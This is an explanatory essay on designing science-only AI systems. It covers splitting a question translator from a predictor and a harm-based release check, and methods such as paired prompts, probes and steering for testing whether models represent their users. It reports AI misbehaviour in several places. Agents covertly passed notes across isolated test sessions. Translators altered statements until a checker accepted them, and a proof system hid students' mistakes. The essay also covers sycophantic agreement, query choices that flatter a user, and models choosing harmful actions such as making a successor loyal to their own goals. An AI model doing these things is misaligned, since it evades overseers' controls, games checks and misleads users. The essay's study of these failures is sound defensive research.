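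## Separating translation, prediction and release

A fixed menu keeps the chemist's conversation away from the scientific component, but something still has to turn "Will this dissolve well enough for an injection?" into a menu entry. Designers can give this job to a translator, a component that talks with her, interprets her question and writes the restricted query. A predictor with no access to the conversation answers the query, and a release check determines whether the answer is released.

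The translator then needs information about the chemist, the predictor about chemistry, and the release check about what people do with such answers. This separation is meant to prevent any component from combining great scientific ability with detailed knowledge of the person who will read its output.

### How Scientist AI divides the work

The 2026 design for Scientist AI by Bengio and colleagues is a detailed plan of this kind. Software first labels the training data, and a predictor learns from it to estimate how probable statements are. Outside code, called the scaffold, then puts questions to the predictor and decides what to release. The predictor gets no training for any conversational role, according to *The Case for Scientist AI* by LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to develop the design. The scaffold therefore talks with the chemist and translates for her.

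The labels separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true". Direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements count as facts. Nearly everything else is recorded as a communication act, meaning that a named source said something at a certain time and place. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that says its product is safe. The predictor learns that the company made the statement, not that the product is safe. Bengio explained in a 2025 talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, that even a claim in a scientific paper is only a communication act. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it has learned.

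During training, the system has to treat a claim's truth as one possible explanation of why a source made it. Three laboratories may report the same solubility because it is correct, or because two of them copied the third.

The labels also let the scaffold query the predictor about either what someone would say or what is true. Suppose that 95% of chemists would call a compound stable because the textbooks do, but recent measurements suggest only a 30% chance that it is. The predictor should then give a 95% probability that a chemist would call the compound stable, and a 30% probability that it is stable. An ordinary language model, which learns to continue human text, has no such clear way to separate the two questions.

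Bengio and colleagues state what the sorting must achieve but give no finished algorithm. The sorting could be difficult even in chemistry, because a database entry of "2.0 mg/ml" might come straight from an instrument or from someone who copied it from a paper. Treating doubtful entries as claims is cautious, but in many fields it leaves few labelled facts to learn from. The requirement to consider whether each claim is true is meant to make up for this shortage. When asked which part of the plan might prove hardest, Bengio said he couldn't completely rule out that the system's internal statements would drift from their ordinary meaning, and he suggested tests for this.

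### What the predictor is asked

A query is a pair (x, y), where y is a statement and x is its context. The predictor returns

Q(y | x) = estimated probability that y is true, given that x is true

For the chemist, y could be "at least 2 milligrams of the compound dissolve per millilitre", and x could be "the liquid is water and the temperature is 25 °C". The predictor returns one number.

"What is the solubility?" isn't a statement, so the scaffold has to ask about several statements. Suppose the predictor gives a 98% probability that the solubility is at least 1 milligram per millilitre, 55% that it is at least 2, and 5% that it is at least 4. Subtracting gives a 43% chance that it lies between 1 and 2 and a 50% chance that it lies between 2 and 4.

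This format gives the predictor much less discretion, since it can't omit an awkward fact, stress a convenient one or choose flattering words. But the scaffold has to select which statements to send to the predictor. If none of them covers whether the compound decomposes in water, the chemist won't find out, however accurate the predictor is. Designers could have the scaffold use a fixed list of questions, much like a safety data sheet, though such lists are limited for unfamiliar substances.

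A predictor can estimate whether a given purification method will work, but answering an open-ended question also requires something else to propose the method first. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* describes the full system as a generator with a neutral estimator that checks its proposals. The estimator can reject bad methods, but the chemist won't learn of a good one that the generator failed to propose.

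The format also leaves room for ambiguity, because the statement y can be in ordinary language. Bengio and colleagues want the predictor to treat an unresolved ambiguity as uncertainty instead of confidently picking one reading. Suppose the chemist's compound dissolves at more than 10 milligrams per millilitre only at the acidity of blood, and there is a 0.3 probability that the question refers to that acidity. The predictor should then answer about 30% when asked whether "the solubility" exceeds 10. The chemist may take this as a sign of weak evidence, although the chemistry is nearly certain and only the question is unclear. The translator therefore has to name the liquid in the query or write a separate query for each liquid.

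The chemist's own claims raise a similar problem. If she says her sample is pure, the translator can put either "the sample is pure" or "the chemist said that the sample is pure" into the context. Suppose the compound has a 90% chance of dissolving as she needs if the sample is pure and a 40% chance if it isn't, and that chemists who say a sample is pure are right 80% of the time. The first query gives 90%, and the second gives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 80%. To answer the second, the predictor needs a population model of how reliable chemists are and, if the context includes her track record, an individual user model. The first query requires neither model, provided the answer states its condition: "90% if the sample is pure".

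### The harm threshold

Before the scaffold releases an answer, it asks the predictor about harm. People first have to specify a harmful event H, such as somebody using the compound's poisonous gas in an attack. The release check compares the probability of H if the answer goes out with its probability if the system says nothing:

increase in harm = logit P(H | context, answer released) − logit P(H | context, nothing released)

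Here logit p is the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). A negative result counts as zero, and the scaffold withholds the answer if the result reaches a threshold, α.

Suppose α is 0.7, which corresponds to roughly doubling the odds. If releasing the answer raises the probability of an attack from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000, the log-odds rise by about 1.1 and the scaffold withholds the answer. If H were instead a minor burn in a teaching laboratory and the answer raised its probability from 10% to 12%, the log-odds would rise by only 0.2 and the scaffold would release the answer, although the added probability is a thousand times larger. Because a log-odds threshold allows much larger increases in probability for common harms than for rare ones, designers may need a different α for each kind of harm.

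To keep the logarithms finite, Bengio and colleagues replace any probability too close to 0 or 1 with a fixed limit. This could undo the strictness about rare harms. With a limit of 1 in 1,000, both attack probabilities would become 1 in 1,000, so the calculated increase would be zero. Designers would have to set the limit well below the probability of any harm that worries them.

Small increases can also add up. If 100 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.05 and the effects added together, every answer would pass the threshold for single answers, but the odds of harm would rise about 150-fold. Bengio and colleagues set a separate limit on the harm from the whole series of answers. They acknowledge that the threshold for single answers doesn't guarantee that this limit is met, so developers must check it separately or assume that it holds. The rule is also based on the assumption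 that saying nothing is safe, which isn't true when a hospital needs an antidote.

Predicting these harms requires a model of how people behave, because an answer's effect on the chance of an attack depends on how attackers find recipes and how often they try to use them. The release check in Scientist AI makes such predictions, so the system as planned isn't the STEM AI that Hubinger described. Designers could instead train two predictors, one on science alone to compute answers and a broader one to decide whether to release them. The broader one would need to model people, but its only output would be the decision to release or withhold. It would still be subject to the impossibility theorem about advice that both attackers and defenders can read, unless it had information about who is asking.

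Somebody must also choose H, which Bengio and colleagues treat as a decision for people and leave open. They admit that a definition of harm able to withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. The definition in their design can be less robust, because only the release check uses it and nobody trains the predictor to avoid H. In his talk, Bengio said that choosing red lines is a social decision, which should be made democratically if possible.

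### Queries that pass every check and mean something else

A translator can fail without producing an error message. If it searches a database for a compound's salt instead of the compound itself, the search runs normally and returns the salt's solubility in the usual units.

The measurements of such failures cited here come from mathematics, where language models translate ordinary statements into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Lean can check whether a statement is well formed, but not whether it is what the mathematician meant. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, tested such translations on 227 statements from four university textbooks. They accepted a translation if it passed Lean's check and two language-model judges each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. In a separate sample, this rule agreed with the majority of human reviewers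 in 54 of 59 cases.

| Translator | Lean accepts | Lean and the AI judges accept | Known mistranslations among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.2 with tools | 87.2% | 57.7% | 23.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% | 1.3% |

All figures are shares of the 227 statements. The last column counts only translations that Lean accepted and the judges rejected, so the true error rates may be higher. Human reviewers confirmed the errors that GPT-5.2 made with tools, and AI reviewers, including Opus 5.5 itself, classified the others. Only one judge graded the two newest models, and these models may have seen the textbooks in training.

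For GPT-5.2 with tools, more than a quarter of the statements that Lean accepted were wrong. The main cause seems to be Lean's error messages. When the researchers gave GPT-5.2 these messages and no other tools, the number of statements that Lean accepted rose from 54 to 203, but the number that the judges also accepted rose only from 45 to 127. The model kept revising a statement until Lean accepted it, and some revisions changed the meaning. Among runs with this feedback, the judges accepted 82.9% of the translations that took one or two steps but only 11.5% of those that took 19 to 24. A translator that needs many attempts should therefore consult the user.

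*LeanSide* (2026) reports a similar problem in a system that translates the steps of students' proofs. Experts judged that it had mistranslated 18 of 1,038 correct steps but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, a student had made a small slip, such as leaving out a transpose, so that the sizes of two matrices didn't match. Lean rejected the faithful translation, and the system repaired the slip despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning. Such a repair can hide a mistake that the student needs to know about.

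One of Zhang and colleagues' examples shows how little has to change. The original statement is that if a nonempty set G of real n × n matrices contains the product of any two of its members and the inverse of each member, then G contains the identity matrix, I. This is true because, for any matrix A in G, the inverse A⁻¹ is also in G, and so is the product A × A⁻¹, which equals I.

The translation looks almost the same:

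- If A and B are in G, then AB is in G.
- If A is in G, then A⁻¹ is in G.
- Therefore I is in G.

But mathlib, Lean's shared library, gives every matrix an "inverse" so that no formula is undefined, using the zero matrix when a matrix isn't invertible. Suppose G contains only the zero matrix, 0. The set isn't empty, 0 × 0 = 0 is in it, and so is 0⁻¹, which the library defines as 0. Both conditions hold, but I isn't in G. The translated statement is false, so a prover could correctly disprove it and lead the mathematician to think that her own true theorem was wrong. Adding the condition that every matrix in G is invertible repairs the translation. One of the AI judges had given the faulty version 10 out of 10, and three human reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2.

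Other mistranslations make a theorem too easy to prove. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that a continuous function f on a nonempty compact set K (on the real line, one that is closed and bounded) reaches a maximum, meaning that there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K. If the translator swaps the order of "there is an x" and "for every y", the statement becomes "for every y in K there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x)". This is trivially true because x can be y itself, so the prover succeeds at once without showing that f reaches a maximum. In a pilot study on graduate-level analysis, 19% of one advanced system's translations changed the meaning in some way.

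Designers can catch many such errors without a model of the user. They can translate the formal query back into ordinary language and show it to her. This would expose the swapped order, and *LeanSide*'s results suggest the return translation is fairly reliable, since it was at fault in only 4 of the 40 mistranslated steps. It wouldn't help with the matrices, because "G contains the inverse of each member" reads like the original. A search for counterexamples would probably find the zero matrix quickly, but it would find nothing wrong with the trivially true version of the maximum theorem. The two checks therefore complement each other. But *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) cautions that automatic checkers miss many defects that a reader can find only by understanding what the statement should say.

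### Can the translator be weaker than the predictor?

Separation is appealing partly because the component that models the chemist needn't be very capable. It doesn't have to discover anything, and it outputs a short query that people can read and compare with her request. Developers could use an older model whose behaviour they understand well for this component, and keep the more powerful system from interacting with her directly.

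The Lean results count against this. The newest general models did far better than GPT-5.2, while models specialised for translation did worse than GPT-5.2, with only 10% to 14% of their statements accepted. A translator also needs to know a good deal of science, because when models questioned users about fluid mechanics problems, the gaps they missed most often were technical ones, such as the numerical method. The general models that translate best also know a lot about people.

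How strong the translator must be depends on the queries it writes. A weak model could probably choose one of 1,024 combinations of compound, liquid, temperature and solid form, which is much easier than stating a theorem about matrices. A richer query language lets the chemist ask more, but it requires a stronger translator and lets that translator pass on more information about her.

A different objection is that the whole system still models its user, however its designers arrange the parts. Bengio and colleagues accept the corresponding point about goals, that a scaffold and a predictor together may form an agent even if the predictor alone isn't one. In his talk, Bengio explained that the scaffold can turn the predictor into an agent by querying it about what an agent would do to achieve some goal. He considers this acceptable as long as people control it, and those who don't want agency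 can avoid such queries.

Knowledge of the user can combine with the predictor's abilities in the same way. Suppose the translator drafts 100 replies meant to sell the chemist a more expensive service, each with an independent 1% chance of persuading her. There is a 63% chance that at least one would work. If the translator is allowed to query the predictor about her reaction to each reply, an accurate predictor would identify any that would work, so even a translator with no skill at persuasion could find one. The predictor can't help with this if the translator can submit only a compound and its conditions.

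Separation doesn't remove the user model, as the objection says, but it still matters which component contains it. A predictor that receives only chemical queries can't tailor its estimates to what this chemist overlooks, but the translator can still mislead her through its choice of query. Suppose she hopes that her compound is stable, and the translator has learned that she likes good news. It could query the predictor about storage in the dark at 4 °C, for which the predictor gives 95%, instead of storage on a laboratory bench, for which it would give 40%. She would then receive an accurate and honestly reported estimate for conditions she didn't mean to ask about.

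### Conditions for the separation to reduce risk

The query has to be the only route by which information about the user reaches the predictor. This is harder to achieve in practice than in a design. Lu and Bengio describe how, in 2026, OpenAI's agents got round a separation between test sessions by leaving one another notes in a shared service for installing software. When a rebuild of the service erased the notes, the agents began again by writing messages in folder names. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A modest translator would be far less inventive than these very capable agents, which were trying to pass hacking tests, but its designers would still have to consider every log, cache and account that the components share.

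A query written in ordinary language can still carry information about the user through its wording. A translator could write "solubility in water" for one kind of user and "aqueous solubility" for another, and the predictor could learn to respond to the difference. If developers trained the components together and rewarded them for users' satisfaction, such a code could develop without anyone intending it, because it raised the ratings. Developers should therefore train the components separately and have simple software rewrite each query in a standard form, which also keeps the query within the information limit of a fixed menu.

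Developers can reward the translator for matching queries that experts wrote for the same conversations, but should never reward it for how much users liked the answers. Otherwise it will learn to choose queries that produce welcome answers, such as asking about storage at 4 °C. The translator also shouldn't write the answer for the user, because it could soften or exaggerate the predictor's result. A fixed template can report the numbers instead, though it will be somewhat harder to read.

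Bengio and colleagues require audited criteria for every selection the scaffold makes, including the choice among self-consistent answers, which Heitzig also assigns to the scaffold. The choice of which statement to ask about seems to need audited criteria too. A language model that translates by its own judgement doesn't meet that standard, so software or people would have to check its queries against written rules, such as a rule that every question about stability must cover room temperature.

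The release check needs to be partly independent of the predictor. If the same predictor computes an answer and judges its harm, a single gap in its information can affect both results. For example, a predictor that lacked the information that a compound gives off a poisonous gas would omit the gas from its answer about safe storage, and would also rate that answer as harmless to release. Lu and Bengio therefore want independent verification, monitoring and limits on access around Scientist AI.

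Finally, the chemist should see the query along with the answer. If she reads "Stable for a year: 95%, in the dark at 4 °C", she can notice that the query didn't cover the conditions on her laboratory bench. The translator can't hide this if the template copies the conditions straight from the query.

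## Testing whether a system models its questioners

A designer who has separated the translator from the predictor may wrongly believe that no information about the chemist reaches the predictor, so someone should test the finished system. Researchers who study general language models have asked them the same question with and without clues about the person, looked for information about the person in the models' internal activity, and altered that information to see whether the answers changed. These methods should also work on a science-only system that takes questions in words, though the last two require access to its internals.

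### The same question with and without clues

Suppose testers ask a system, "How much of this compound dissolves in plain water at 25 °C?" In one version the question follows a remark about the weather, and in the other it follows "I've promised my manager that it dissolves easily." The promise shouldn't affect the reply, because the question specifies everything the right answer depends on. A remark about making tablets would be a poor choice for the second version, because a helpful system might reasonably add the solubility at the acidity of blood. The first version includes the weather remark because any extra words can change a language model's answer.

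The testers have to decide in advance what counts as a change. They might count a figure that differs by more than 10%, a warning that appears in only one answer, or a stated confidence that moves by more than 5 points.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two answers to identical text may also differ. To measure this, the testers ask the neutral version twice. Suppose the two answers differ for 4% of questions, and that the clue raises the rate to 10%. To detect that difference, each group must contain n questions:

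n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits to 5% the risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The result is 7.84 × (0.0384 + 0.09)/0.0036, or about 280. The testers would ask 280 questions twice in the neutral version and another 280 once in each version. If the clue raised the rate only to 5%, they would need about 6,700 questions in each group.

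Some systems always give the same answer to the same text, so their baseline rate of change is zero. Even for these systems, if no answers change across 280 questions, the true rate could still be about 1%. Testing many clues requires a stricter standard for each, because with 20 clues that have no effect, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to have an effect at the 5% level.

In a separated system, the testers should compare the translator's queries as well as the final answers. A translator that sends queries about storage at 4 °C for the hopeful chemist and about a laboratory bench for everyone else has modelled her, even if the predictor answers both queries correctly. To test the predictor, they can send it identical queries from different people's accounts. If the answers differ by more than the baseline, information about the questioner is probably reaching the predictor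 by some route other than the query.

In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues ran a large test of this kind on general language models. They compared 280 user identities in four equal groups: prominent people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. Claude received each identity's email address and a short note on the person's background, much as a coding assistant might. For each task, the researchers paired every identity with the same 100 or so items and measured how far the results moved from the average for ordinary Americans.

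With prominent people in AI, Claude's estimated chance of solving very hard exam questions fell by an average of only 1.5 percentage points, and its stated confidence that it would follow through on its own decisions fell by 1.4 points. Some individuals had much larger effects. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence that it would follow through fell by 5.0 points, and it treated borderline requests as suspicious 7.3 points less often. When Zhong and colleagues repeated parts of the test on 24 models from six families, 22 reported lower confidence to her than to ordinary users, though the difference was statistically significant in only 16.

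Their pilot study is more encouraging for science, because identity had no effect on tasks with fairly objective answers, where the model's score was already close to perfect. So a system might give everybody the same solubility for a compound and still report slightly different confidence to different people. That would be a fault in a calibrated system, because the evidence about the compound is the same.

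Reading a model's written reasoning would not have revealed most of this. In the main experiment, the reasoning explicitly mentioned the user's identity in only 0.84% of trials. Prompts that said the user worked on AI alignment led to far more comments about the user and about being tested than prompts that named a recognisable person. Testers who state a person's attributes may therefore be measuring the model's reaction to an unusual prompt. An email address or a spelling habit is a more realistic clue.

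### Answers that move towards the questioner's view

The system can infer from the promise to the manager which answer the chemist hopes for. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with its user sycophancy. *Sycophancy under Pressure* (2025) reports that a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered 89.8% of a set of multiple-choice science questions correctly, but only 53.5% when the prompts were misleading. Testers could expect to detect an effect that large with about 20 questions in each group.

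Some shifts of this kind are justified. If an experienced chemist says she has measured a solubility of 5 milligrams per millilitre, that is evidence, and a good system should take it into account. A test should therefore use hopes or unsupported opinions, which are not evidence about the compound. Some versions of the test should attribute the same wrong figure to an old database, to show whether the answer shifts towards the user's view in particular or towards any number in the prompt.

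Some of a model's tendency to side with the user exists before it is trained as an assistant. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters at each stage of training. In one test, the model read a description of a user's background and beliefs, then chose between two positions on a question in politics, philosophy or language technology. The base models, which had learned only to continue text, chose the user's side in 71% to 72% of cases. The rate was 80% to 92% after training on example conversations, and 92% to 94% in the finished models.

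The pattern was different on mathematical and medical questions, where Yang and colleagues measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user objected. The base models did so 59% to 78% of the time, and the finished ones 43% to 68%. So a developer couldn't count on removing sycophancy by leaving out the final stage of training, in which a model learns from people's preferences between answers. But all three base models had learned from general text, so these results don't show what a model trained only on science would do.

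The comparison between models is also less reliable than it appears from the figures. The test of objections comes from a benchmark called SycEval, and *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) found that how often a model gave way depended partly on where the benchmark's templates placed an instruction about the output format. Such a detail can change which of two models looks more sycophantic. The neutral and suggestive versions of a question should therefore match in layout as well as in length.

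A system doesn't need much of a user model to agree with someone. It has to register the person's opinion, but not her age, job or character. But a study of the models' internals found that agreement depends on more than copying a word from the prompt.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, used questions from subjects such as physics and chemistry. They kept those that a model answered correctly when it had no hint and wrongly when the user had named a wrong answer. They then ran the model on the version with the opinion, but replaced its internal activity at one layer with the activity from the plain version. If the correct answer came back, that layer had been carrying the effect. They measured the recovery as

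recovery = (preference after replacement − preference with opinion) / (preference without opinion − preference with opinion)

where "preference" is how strongly the model favours the right answer over the wrong one. Suppose it is +4 without the opinion, −2 with it, and +1 after the replacement. The recovery is then 3/6, so that layer accounts for half of the effect.

In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, recovery began to rise around layer 12, but the model did not start selecting its answer until layer 17, so the opinion was already present by then. Most of it was carried by a small number of attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text. Largely the same heads were active when the questions had no lettered options, and their effects were similar when the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words.

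Switching off a few of these heads removed most of the agreement but only slightly reduced accuracy on plain questions. The effect was spread over more heads in the two other models. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", a different set of heads suppressed the correct answer, so a developer who had removed the first mechanism would still have to test for the second.

### Knowledge that doesn't change the answers

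Paired questions can't detect information that a system has but doesn't use, so researchers have to look for it in the system's internal activity. Paired questions can also miss information that the system uses only occasionally. If a clue changes the answer to one question in a thousand, a sample of 280 questions has only a 24% chance of including such a question.

The idea that chatbots contain a model of their user began as a conjecture. In *The System Model and the User Model*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) observed that ChatGPT had to choose a gender when addressing someone in Portuguese. In one conversation it used masculine forms until the user mentioned wearing a dress, then switched to feminine ones. They suggested that chatbots might represent such attributes in any language and that a dashboard could display them, but called the argument "tentative and untested".

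A year later Wattenberg and Viégas were among the researchers who tested it. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, had language models write thousands of conversations in which the user had a given age, gender, education or economic status. They ran these through an open model, LLaMa2Chat-13B, and trained linear probes on its internal activity. A probe multiplies each number in the internal state by a learned weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability:

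P(attribute) = σ(w · h)

Here h is the internal state, w is the list of weights, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time on conversations that were not in their training data.

Before each reading, however, the researchers added the words "I think the gender of this user is", or the equivalent for another attribute. This prompts the model to work out the attribute, so high accuracy shows that it can, but not that it had already done so while answering the user's question. The researchers also trained a second set of probes on the end of the user's own message, without the added words. These were nearly as accurate, at 91% to 96%.

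Invented conversations may also make the task too easy. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained one set of probes on prompts that openly stated something about the user. On a scale where 1 is perfect, these probes scored 0.98 to 0.99 on similar prompts but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.66 to 0.72 there. A probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that a system represents nothing about its users, especially if the probe's training examples were unlike real questions.

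People reveal a lot about themselves without stating it. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) cites an earlier finding by Staab and colleagues that leading models could recover personal attributes from ordinary text. Scientific questions probably contain fewer hints than personal messages, but a chemist's choice of units, abbreviations or compound may be enough for a model to infer something about them.

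If a probe predicts that a chemist asking about a molecule's solubility develops medicines, it may be detecting only the molecule's structure, which the system has to represent to calculate the solubility. Testers should therefore train and check the probe on questions about the same molecules from different kinds of people. They should also compare its accuracy with that of always guessing the most common answer. If 90% of the questioners in the sample are professional chemists, guessing "professional" every time is right 90% of the time.

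As with the probes for evaluation awareness, even an accurate probe doesn't show that the system uses the information the probe detects. A model's internal state can encode that the questioner is a chemist without that information affecting the solubility the model reports.

### Altering what the system represents

Researchers test whether a representation affects a model's answers by changing it and looking at the output. In the dashboard study, they pushed LLaMa2Chat's internal state towards one user attribute or its opposite, then gave the model 30 questions whose answers might depend on that attribute. Another language model compared the two answers and matched them to the right attributes in 93% to 100% of cases. Some changes affected the facts in the answers as well as the style. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot at first offered direct and connecting flights. After the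 researchers set the user's economic status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

Holmov and colleagues built a method for reading and changing such beliefs. A language model reads a real conversation and gives probabilities for multiple-choice answers about the user. A second copy of the model answers the same questions without seeing the conversation. One small component compresses the first copy's internal state into 128 numbers, and another adds them to the second copy's internal state. The researchers train both components until the two copies give nearly the same answers. Because the second copy never sees the conversation, the 128 numbers must contain what the first copy inferred about the user.

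Changing these numbers in Llama-3.1-8B reversed 78% of its answers about a chosen attribute, such as the user's gender. The same kind of change to the full internal state reversed 21%, and a random change of equal size reversed 13%. The intervention was not very precise, because it also changed 37% of the answers about other attributes.

Those answers were about the user, so they show only that the researchers could control the model's belief about the user. Refusals are stronger evidence that the belief matters. When the researchers changed what the model had inferred about the user's intentions, it became more or less likely to refuse the same harmful request. A release check built on such a model would therefore depend on a guess about the user, even if nobody had designed it to.

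Adding a representation can also mislead researchers, because adding it strongly enough might produce behaviour that no real conversation would cause. It therefore also helps to remove a representation that a real clue has produced. If the clue's effect disappears, the system was probably relying on that representation.

Yan and colleagues tested this with film recommendations. They wrote matched conversations that differed only in small hints about the user's race, gender or age, such as a mention of Kwanzaa, and gave them to five models. Depending on the model, four to seven of the nine kinds of hint significantly changed the recommendations. Larger differences in internal activity between the hinted and neutral conversations often went with larger changes in the recommendations, with a correlation of up to 0.87. In the three models where they tried it, subtracting the part of the internal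 state associated with a hint could suppress its effect. This often worked better than instructing the model to ignore demographics, which sometimes increased the stereotyping.

Films are a matter of taste, so the result doesn't show that the same hints would change an answer about solubility. Whether the researchers could remove one attribute without affecting another depended on the model and the attribute.

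Testers of a scientific system could combine the methods as follows. The last column gives the most likely explanation for one attribute, such as whether the questioner is a beginner.

| Answers with and without the clue | Probe | Altering the representation | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Fails | Nothing found to alter | No user model that these tests can detect |
| Same | Succeeds | No effect | The system has the information but doesn't use it on these questions |
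| Same | Succeeds | Adding it changes answers | The system can use the information, but ordinary clues are too weak or rarely matter |
| Different | Succeeds | Removing it restores the answer | The system uses a user model |
| Different | Fails | Nothing found to alter | The probe missed the user model, or the wording alone changed the answer |

None of this rules out a system that behaves differently because it recognises the test, so the questions and clues should be realistic.

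### What scientific papers teach about people

Training only on science could plausibly avoid the problem for a program like AlphaFold, because protein sequences contain no information about a reader. It may not work for a system that understands questions in words, which has to learn from papers and textbooks that people wrote for other people.

Inferring things about the author helps a model predict how a scientific paper continues. An author who spells "colour" the British way will probably do so again, and one who gives pressures in pounds per square inch is likely to give temperatures in Fahrenheit. Training therefore rewards these inferences even if every document is scientific. When the chemist types a question, she is the writer, and the model makes the same kinds of inferences about her.

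The scientific literature also contains information about readers and motives. Textbooks explain more to beginners than to specialists, and clinical trial reports list their funders. Some journals publish reviewers' reports with the authors' replies, in which the authors thank the reviewers and describe making the requested changes. A model trained on enough of these exchanges might learn to give way to a confident objection. Papers about AI describe language models, the people who use them and the tests that developers run on them.

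Removing all this would also remove the names and motives that a system such as Scientist AI needs to weigh conflicting claims.

### Removing text before training

Developers can remove particular subjects from the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a filter for text related to biological threats. The filter first searches each document for terms on a list, such as "pathogen". A trained classifier then checks whether the documents containing those terms are about biological threats. The second step keeps harmless documents that use a listed term.

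Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered out individual tokens of medical content instead of whole documents. This removed as much medical ability while doing less damage to other abilities. For their largest models, filtering in effect made training on medicine 7,000 times less efficient. The method became more effective as the models grew.

A developer could filter scientific papers in small pieces, dropping the acknowledgements and keeping the chemistry. But clues about people are harder for a classifier to recognise than medical vocabulary because they are scattered through ordinary sentences. No filter could remove British spelling, units and choice of topic without rewriting most of the literature. Rathi and Radford also found that developers could still align the filtered models on medical topics. So a model can learn how to respond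 to a subject later, even if it lacks knowledge of that subject from its original training. Training a science-only system on example conversations could teach it about users in the same way.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to removing a system's knowledge of its own situation. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on general web text, with and without discussion of AI. Their filter removed 9.3% of the documents in the main training data, including stories about hostile machines such as HAL 9000, and they replaced these with repeats of other documents. The filtered model kept some basic knowledge of AI.

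They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and described situations in which it could choose a safe action or a harmful one, such as making its successor loyal to its own goals. The unfiltered model chose the harmful action 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%. On questions from a separate set of sources, the rates were 40% and 22%. Adding invented documents about well-behaved AI systems reduced the rates much more than filtering did, to 9% and 6%.

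Filtering thus affected how the models behaved in the role of an AI, but didn't stop them from taking that role. One sentence in the prompt was enough to assign the role, and the rest of the prompt described the situation. The experiment doesn't show whether the filtered model could have worked out unaided that it was an AI, or who was using it. Likewise, a developer who removes every description of drug companies from a science-only system's training data gains little if the software adds "This user works for a drug company" to each query.

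There appears to be no published test of whether a language model trained only on science models its questioners, although such models have existed for years. *SciBERT* (2019) presents one trained on a large collection of scientific text, but tests how well it processes scientific language, not what it infers about the people supplying the text. The evidence for user models comes from general chatbots, and the filtering experiments started from general web text and removed one subject. Neither supports a confident prediction about a model trained only on papers.

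Researchers could run the missing experiment with a moderate amount of computing. They could train one model on papers and textbooks, a second on the same text with acknowledgements, peer reviews and papers about AI removed, and a third on an equal amount of general text. Each training run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a chip widely used for AI, so three models of that size would take about 60,000. The researchers should test all three before and after teaching them to answer questions, because the example conversations could teach a model to represent its user even if the scientific text had not. If the model trained on papers reacted to the chemist's promise to her manager nearly as often as the general one did, restricting the subject matter would have done little to stop it from modelling her.
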